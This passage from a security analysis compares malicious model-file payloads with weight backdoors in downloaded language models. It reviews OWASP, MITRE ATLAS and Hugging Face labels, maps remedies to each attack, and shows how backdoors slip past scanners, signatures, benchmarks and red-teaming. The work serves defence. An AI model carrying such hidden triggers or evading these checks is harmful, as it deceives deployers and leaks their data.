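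The history of template attacks gives some support to both explanations. Hodgkinson saw no exploitation in January 2026, and malspark found two criminal campaigns in November after searching the whole hub. People found the attacks once they looked properly, but the search did not uncover a large number of old, unnoticed ones. It found two accounts, and Mir2k uploaded its files only four days before the scan, according to ThreatRoundup's dates.

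Based on this evidence, ordinary criminals probably rarely use weight backdoors, because they have easier ways to make money. The evidence supports almost no conclusions about targeted attacks by patient, well-funded groups.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to run a backdoor detector on a large random sample of models. If a detector finds nothing in n models and its detection rate is d, a standard approximation gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of models that have backdoors:

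```
upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × d)
```

MalHug found malicious models at a rate of 1 in 7,800. To show that weight backdoors are no more common, researchers would need to test about 27,000 models with a detector that catches 88% of backdoored models, and find none. At an hour of computing per model, 1,000 graphics cards could finish in a little over a day. If researchers tested only 1,000 models and found none, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 290, which is too high to be reassuring.

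The detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because the 0.88 comes from heavily poisoned models. If the rate for realistic backdoors were 0.10, the survey would need about 234,000 models. The organisers could measure the rate by secretly adding harmless backdoored models to the sample, made by people who had not seen the detector, and counting how many it flagged. They would also need reviewers, since a 2% false-alarm rate would leave about 540 of the 27,000 models to investigate.

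Investigators who confirmed a backdoor would then have to find out who planted it, if anyone did. It could be a developer's fingerprint, a researcher's demonstration or an accident of training. Zhao and colleagues could often separate demonstrations from theft by reading the code, which shows where stolen data goes. Weights contain no such clue, so investigators would have to examine the account's other uploads, how it advertised the model, and whether anyone would benefit from the trigger.

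Upload dates would be especially useful. If weight backdoors have gone undetected, a good survey should find some that are several years old, just as MalHug found file payloads from 2022. If attackers have avoided weight backdoors because templates and scripts are easier, old uploads should contain none, and weight backdoors should begin to appear after hubs start blocking malicious templates and loading scripts.

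Investigators could also collect evidence after an incident. A company that discovers an unexplained data leak or a series of wrong approvals by a model could keep an exact copy of the model, with its adapters, template and tokenizer, before replacing it. Investigators could then test the copy on the inputs from the incident, which may contain the trigger and which hub surveys don't have.

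## What guidance documents and hub labels say about each attack

Most people who download a model will see a checklist, an auditor's question or a label next to a file, rather than backdoor experiments or hub-wide scans. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, and they appear in procurement questionnaires. The wording of these lists therefore affects what suppliers check and what buyers believe the suppliers have checked.

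Careful guidance would name both file payloads and weight backdoors, distinguish between them, and give a remedy for each. Most widely used texts do only part of this.

### OWASP's 2025 entries

OWASP's LLM04:2025 entry, "Data and Model Poisoning", first defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare). A later paragraph covers both malicious pickling and backdoors. OWASP evidently knew that a pickle payload is not poisoned data, since it calls the risk "beyond data poisoning", but it still lists the payload under the poisoning heading.

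After that paragraph, the entry mentions pickle only in its list of further reading. None of the five example attacks uses a malicious file. The last one involves a trigger, and OWASP warns that it could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution". A backdoored model can run commands only if someone has given it a tool for doing so or runs the text it produces, but a reader could easily assume that hidden command execution comes from a pickle payload.

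The ten remedies are mostly for people who train models. They include tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors, keeping datasets under version control and watching the training loss. Someone who has downloaded a finished model has neither the dataset nor the training loss, but can still check the model's answers against trusted sources, look for odd outputs and red-team the system, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. These steps might reveal a weight backdoor if a test input happens to contain the trigger.

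None of the ten remedies would stop a pickle file from running code. OWASP uses "strict sandboxing" to mean limiting the model's exposure to unverified data sources, instead of running software in an isolated environment, the usual meaning.

OWASP's LLM03:2025, "Supply Chain", is more useful to a downloader. OWASP notes that model cards, the descriptions publishers write for their models, do not guarantee where a model came from. It recommends using models only from verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, and red-teaming a model on the tasks it will do. It adds that someone can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. It also suggests testing supplied models for anomalies, but calls these techniques "emerging".

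The entry is less reliable on what inspection can reveal. It describes models as "binary black boxes" for which static inspection offers little assurance. That is a fair description of the weights but not of a pickle file, whose imports anyone can list without loading it. A reader who believed it might skip a file scan that would have caught an ordinary reverse shell. The same passage mentions backdoors that a repository's "safety evaluations" have failed to identify, which suggests that hubs look for them.

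Several of the example attacks mix the two mechanisms:

- In one, a compromised model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs in certain contexts". Biased answers in certain contexts are what a weight backdoor produces, and it needs no code to do so.
- In another, an attacker alters a LoRA adapter to include "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code". After a merge, this code is supposed to activate while the model runs and let the attacker manipulate its outputs. But merging an adapter only adds numbers to numbers, so code in the adapter's file would not become part of the merged model. An investigator who took the example literally would search the server for a program that does not exist.
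- A fake copy of a withdrawn model, WizardLM, contains "malware and backdoors". The phrase could mean a learned trigger or remote access to the computer.

One example describes a weight backdoor correctly. In it, an attacker fine-tunes an open model for insurance work so that it scores well on safety benchmarks but has "very targeted triggers", then publishes it on Hugging Face, targeting people who trust the scores.

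OWASP also calls two demonstrations actual attacks. One is PoisonGPT, which OWASP says bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. Mithril Security had changed only the model's weights, so a scanner for malicious code had nothing to find and there was no check to bypass. The other is HiddenLayer's hijack of the conversion service. HiddenLayer had no evidence that anyone had abused the service. A reader could reasonably conclude from these examples that criminals already distribute altered weights, but no public incident supports that.

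LLM03 lists ten remedies of its own, bringing the total across the two entries to twenty. None of them mentions safetensors, restricted loading or scanning a model file for dangerous functions. The closest is the advice to patch outdated components, which would lead a PyTorch user to a version with restricted loading on by default.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition to 3 August 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives 4 August. Supply Chain fell from third to fourth and Data and Model Poisoning from fourth to fifth, because Excessive Agency, the entry on models with too much power to act, rose from sixth to third.

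HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide by a company that teaches hacking, places the danger of pickle files under Supply Chain. According to HackerDNA, OWASP now also warns that safer file formats reduce the risk without removing it, because an attacker can put a backdoor in an ONNX computation graph. The poisoning entry covers backdoors that stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears. HackerDNA says behavioural testing alone gives only weak assurance against these.

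These changes make the list better reflect the difference between the attacks. A pickle payload is a fault in the file the user received, and the user can avoid it by changing the format or the loader. Nobody can patch a weight backdoor in the ordinary way. HackerDNA lists the options as rechecking the data, retraining the model or replacing it, and replacement is usually the realistic choice for someone who only downloaded the model.

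The entries still do not fully separate the two attacks. Respan's account of the Supply Chain entry includes adapters, conversion services and platforms that host merged models, all of which can deliver either attack. Its account of the poisoning entry includes model distribution, so a backdoored adapter on a public hub belongs in both entries.

OWASP also widened each entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that Supply Chain now includes "artifact-trust failure", which Respan explains as a promoted model that turns out not to match its description. The fake Qwen2 and Privacy Filter repositories are examples. The poisoning entry now includes fine-tuning subversion, which means using fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install targeted triggers. Lelle's and Kaplan's adapters fall under that heading.

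The reordering has a side effect for anyone who cites entries by number. Respan's mapping of the three editions shows that the numbers nearest to this subject have changed meaning each time:

| Number | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
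| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

A supplier's statement that its models "passed LLM04" could refer to poisoning or to the supply chain, depending on the year. Respan recommends recording the edition with every finding.

Incidents count for a quarter of the new ranking and a vote by practitioners for three quarters. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public sources and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Invicti reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which well-defended systems produce few public exploits. Weight backdoors could also have a low count, because their victims may mistake them for ordinary bugs. Incident data can help rank file payloads, but it can't show how common hidden triggers are.

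### How MITRE sorts the attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS distinguishes the two attacks more clearly than OWASP does. It has separate entries for changed weights and for malware under a broad technique that MITRE D3FEND lists as "Manipulate AI Model".

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers only weights. An attacker may edit them directly, train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it or otherwise interfere with its training. An attacker can plant a trigger in much the same ways, but the definition doesn't mention triggers. Under the definition, the changed behaviour may be limited to certain categories, topics, concepts or facts, or may be a general loss of quality. PoisonGPT fits this better than Lelle's filter does, because the filter misbehaves on a phrase and can do so whatever the rest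 of the prompt is about.

MITRE's *Embed Malware* covers malicious code in model files. It gives pickle as an example of an unsafe format and notes that a model with embedded malware may still work as expected, which fits the case of a payload inserted ahead of a real model's own instructions. MITRE also links the technique to later goals such as running programs, controlling the machine remotely or stealing data.

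The distinction is less clear in ATLAS's supply-chain category. MITRE's *Model*, the entry on compromised models, explains that loading a model often means executing saved code in the model file, then adds that attackers can compromise these files "with traditional malware, or through some adversarial AI techniques". This wording ties both attacks to code that runs on loading. The entry has good reason to cover both, since it describes how a model reaches its victim and not what the model does afterward. But a reader who started there would not learn that a model can be dangerous when nothing in its files executes.

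MITRE's *AI Artifacts* is another entry that covers only payloads. It describes attackers who compromise a whole system through a model or dataset, using pickle files, bundled scripts or notebooks. It fits the fake Privacy Filter better than *Embed Malware* does, because that repository did its damage through `loader.py` and did not need a malicious model file.

Hostile chat templates do not clearly fit any of these definitions. The timdedid templates, for example, only inserted text that told the model to run a command. The parent technique is broad enough to include them because it covers changes to a model's behaviour in general. Neither of the two narrower entries fits, since the text was not a weight change or malware.

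D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files or processes. Its pages for all five of these techniques list no such objects yet, so a defender who looks up either attack finds a definition but no countermeasures.

### What the labels on Hugging Face refer to

Hugging Face's documentation mentions malware, pickle exploits and the scanners that look for them, but contains no claim that the hub tests for weight backdoors. The hub's list of a pickle file's imports is more informative than a single verdict because users can see what the scanner read.

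The pages are less clear about what a pass leaves out, and a clean result comes with no reminder that the scanners did not test the model's answers. The ambiguous phrase "code contained within model weights" could also mislead a user who knows that weights determine a model's behaviour into thinking that a tool that checks the weights for code has checked the behaviour too.

The table below compares the texts. For the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, it follows the accounts by HackerDNA and Respan.

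| Text | File payloads | Weight backdoors | Both in one entry? | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM04:2025 | Yes, as malicious pickling | Yes, with a trigger | Yes | Several for backdoors, mainly during training; none for payloads |
| OWASP, LLM03:2025 | As "malware" and "malicious code", without mention of pickle | Yes, with triggers | Yes | Shared ones, such as signing and red-teaming; none on formats or loaders |
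| Supply Chain, 2026 | Yes, including pickle | Backdoors in ONNX graphs; adapters as a route | Yes | Safer formats, with a warning; signing and hashes |
| Data and Model Poisoning, 2026 | Not in these accounts | Yes, with a trigger | No | Checking data again, retraining or replacing the model |
| MITRE D3FEND, Manipulate AI Model | Yes | Changed weights, without mention of a trigger | Yes | None listed |
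| MITRE, Poison AI Model | No | Changed weights, without mention of a trigger | No | None listed |
| MITRE, Embed Malware | Yes, including pickle | No | No | None listed |
| MITRE, Model | As "traditional malware" | As "adversarial AI techniques" | Yes | None listed |
| MITRE, AI Artifacts | Yes, including scripts | No | No | None listed |
| Hugging Face's scanning pages | Yes | No | No | Scans and import lists for payloads; none for backdoors |

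### Which remedy works against which attack

The usual recommendations help against one attack, the other or both, and guidance that gives them as a single list hides this.

| Remedy | Against a file payload | Against a weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Removes code from the weights file; leaves the repository's scripts and templates | No effect |
| Restricted loading | Blocks functions outside an approved list, if the loader has no flaw | No effect |
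| Loading on an isolated machine | Limits what the payload can reach | Limits harm only while the model stays there |
| File scanning | Catches known functions; weaker against new ones | No effect |
| Signing and hashes | Reveal changes made after the publisher signed | The same |
| Bill of materials | Shows which systems contain a bad file | The same, including models that absorbed a bad adapter |
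| Red-teaming | Usually misses it, because testers judge the answers | Works if the testers happen to use the trigger |
| Backdoor detection | No effect | Catches some kinds, mainly those its developers anticipated |
| Limits on the model's tools and permissions | No effect, because the payload acts through the operating system | Reduce what a triggered model can do |

A company may load a new model on a separate machine and move it to production servers if it finds no suspicious processes. This is a reasonable test for a payload that executes when the model is loaded, but not for one that executes only when someone runs the model. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor, because the trigger may arrive months later in a customer's document.

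Red-teaming has the opposite weakness. Testers who load a malicious pickle file to question the model run its payload before they ask anything. If the file holds a working model, its answers will look normal and the test report will be favourable, so testers need to check the file before loading it.

In both 2025 entries, OWASP recommends a bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components. The inventory won't detect either attack, but it helps a company respond after someone else does. If Hugging Face removes a malicious repository, a company with an accurate inventory can find every product that uses that repository. This matters especially for adapters, because a merged adapter no longer exists as a separate file. Unless someone recorded the merge, the company would have no simple way to find out which of its models contain the malicious weights.

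OWASP's list covers limits on what the model can do in a separate entry, Excessive Agency, which gives the causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. One of Respan's examples is an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. In Kaplan's pharmaceutical demonstration, a rule outside the model that allowed email only to company addresses would have stopped the leak, whatever the weights contained. Such a rule would not protect the owner of Lelle's prompt-injection filter, because the harm there is the model's wrong label.

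Advice on limiting what a model can do to guard against prompt injection does not always work for backdoored models. HackerDNA recommends programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, under which an agent is in danger if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA says that removing any one of the three closes the serious attack path, but this is wrong for a backdoored model. The pharmaceutical assistant needed no untrusted content, because the attacker had already put the instruction in the weights and the laboratory's own data served as the trigger. Only removing the assistant's access to that data or to outside email addresses would have helped.

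### What a signature proves

Model signing uses the same mathematics as signed software. The publisher has two linked keys, a private one that they keep secret and a public one that anybody can use. They run the model's files through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and then sign the fingerprint with the private key. The user computes the fingerprint of the files they received and checks it against the signature with the public key:

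```
publisher:   s = Sign( private key, Hash(files) )
user:        Verify( public key, Hash(received files), s )  →  valid or invalid
```

A valid signature means that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. TechRadar's *Supply chain threats highlight security gaps in LLMs and AI* says this ensures the model's authenticity and integrity and prevents tampering. The last claim is imprecise, since a signature can't stop anyone from changing a file, though it lets users detect the change if they check before loading.

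The calculation uses only bytes and keys, without running the model, so the result doesn't depend on what the model does. The toy classifier from earlier had backdoored weights of 2, −1 and 10. If the attacker signs that file, the user's check correctly returns "valid". If someone then repairs the file by changing the 10 back to 0.1, the check correctly returns "invalid".

An attacker can also sign a pickle file that opens a reverse shell, and the signature will prove only that the attacker's key signed it.

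Signing helps when the publisher is honest and someone else tampers with the files. If an intruder replaced weights in the hub's storage, the publisher's signature would no longer match. An attacker with a leaked access token could upload files to a respected account but could not sign them without the private key, which the publisher should keep separate from the token. A user who accepts only files with the publisher's valid signature would be safe from both, whether the intruder had added code or a trigger.

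It helps much less in other cases:

- **The publisher is the attacker.** The Mir2k account replaced its own clean templates with malicious ones, and it could have signed the new versions just as easily.
- **The user expects the wrong key.** Open-OSS could have put a valid signature of its own on the fake Privacy Filter. Only someone who knew that the signature should be OpenAI's would have noticed.
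- **The publisher is honest but mistaken.** A developer who trains on text from the web could pick up an attacker's poisoned documents, as in the pre-training experiment that Davies and Gal report, and sign the resulting model in good faith.
- **The owner signs too late.** If a conversion service alters the weights, the publisher's old signature doesn't cover the new safetensors file. An owner who signs the new file without comparing the tensors gives the altered weights a genuine signature.

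The signature must also cover the right files. If a publisher signs only the weights, attackers can still change the chat template, the tokenizer or the repository's Python code.

Signed provenance, a record of how a developer trained a model, would give users more information. It could name the dataset and the base model, so users would know whom to ask and what to inspect. But the record would still contain only the signer's claims. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could use the agreed algorithm and data and still hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training.

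### The case for one label

Both attacks reach users through downloads from a hub. A user who refuses models from unknown accounts therefore avoids many examples of both, without needing to know whether the danger is in the code or the weights.

A company also usually has one process for approving outside components. The same person can ask a supplier who trained the model, whether the files are signed and what went into the training data. If a software-security team checks only the files and a machine-learning team checks only accuracy, nobody could be left responsible for the supplier. Verma and Patel propose remedies at this level, including a common trust standard for models, hub-enforced signatures, and a network for sharing information about AI threats.

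Hybrid attacks such as Sleepy Pickle and the conversion hijack strengthen the argument because they begin with code and can end with altered weights. A team responsible for only one type of attack might stop investigating halfway.

Writers in the field also commonly use "poisoning" for both attacks. Liu and colleagues call pickle attacks "model supply chain poisoning" in the title of their paper, and readers will know from the word "pickle" which attack they mean. This usage is too common to change by insisting that only corrupted training counts as poisoning.

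### The case against it

Using the same words for both attacks causes more trouble when a remedy depends on them. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* describes Anthropic's backdoored models and then, under the heading "Poisoned Models", files that open reverse shells. Its advice on detection and prevention starts with validating and tracking data. That is sensible against data poisoning but irrelevant to a reverse shell, which runs no matter how carefully the user has curated a dataset.

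The same confusion can make an honest answer misleading. If a buyer's questionnaire asks, "Do you check third-party models for poisoning?", a supplier who runs PickleScan on every file can answer yes. A buyer who has read about sleeper agents may then record that the supplier tests for hidden triggers. If the questionnaire had asked separately about code in model files and learned triggers, the supplier would have had to answer yes to the first and no to the second.

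Using one label for both attacks can also make a partial fix look complete. A company that moves all its models to safetensors has addressed the serious danger of files that run malicious code when loaded. It might then mark "model poisoning" as resolved in its risk register, even though the weights are no more trustworthy than before.

A responder who is told only that a laptop loaded a "poisoned model" does not know whether to first change the laptop's passwords or review the decisions that relied on the model.

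A single label is easiest to justify for choosing suppliers, so an entry such as OWASP's could keep both attacks under "supply chain" as long as it matched each remedy to an attack. It is hardest to justify for scan results, which should name the specific attack because the scan has tested for only one of them.

### Do users read a clean scan as covering both?

The objection that people misread clean scans is plausible, but there appears to be no survey or experiment on what model users think a clean result rules out. Liu and colleagues doubt that users can judge displayed import names, but that is a different problem, and they did not test that doubt on users either.

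The available evidence shows how people who write about security simplify the remedies. *OOSC4 AI Odyssey*, a set of conference slides on the website of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, states that safetensors or ONNX "removes the entire attack surface" and that "Signed = Trusted". The slides are about pickle exploits, and the speaker may have explained the limits aloud. Taken on their own, they are wrong about weight backdoors, and they contradict the warning about ONNX in OWASP's 2026 edition. They do argue that scanners fail, but they present the file format and the signature as reliable instead.

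An article in SC Media, a trade publication, similarly blurs the distinction between scanning a file and examining the model in it. It reports that OWASP recommends scanning LoRA adapter files for anomalies, and a later heading reads "Scan everything: From pull requests to safetensors". OWASP's 2025 supply-chain entry refers to anomaly detection and robustness tests on supplied models, which involve examining how a model behaves or how its weights are distributed. A reader of the article could reasonably run a file scanner on a safetensors adapter and think no further checks were needed.

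Both examples come from professional writers, so they can't show how often developers make the mistake. A small experiment could measure this. Researchers could show developers the same model page with a clean scan result and ask which attacks the result rules out. Half would see a general label such as "safe", and half would see "no malicious code found; learned behaviour not tested". If 50% of the first group wrongly ruled out a hidden trigger but only 30% of the second did, a study with 100 developers in each group would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

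Hubs could adopt the second label without waiting for the study. Respan gives similar advice to people who test AI systems. It says they can end up "reporting a clean result on ground it never covered" and recommends marking anything that was not tested as untested. For Hugging Face, judging by the published descriptions of its scanners, that would mean adding "weights not tested for backdoors" to every scan result.
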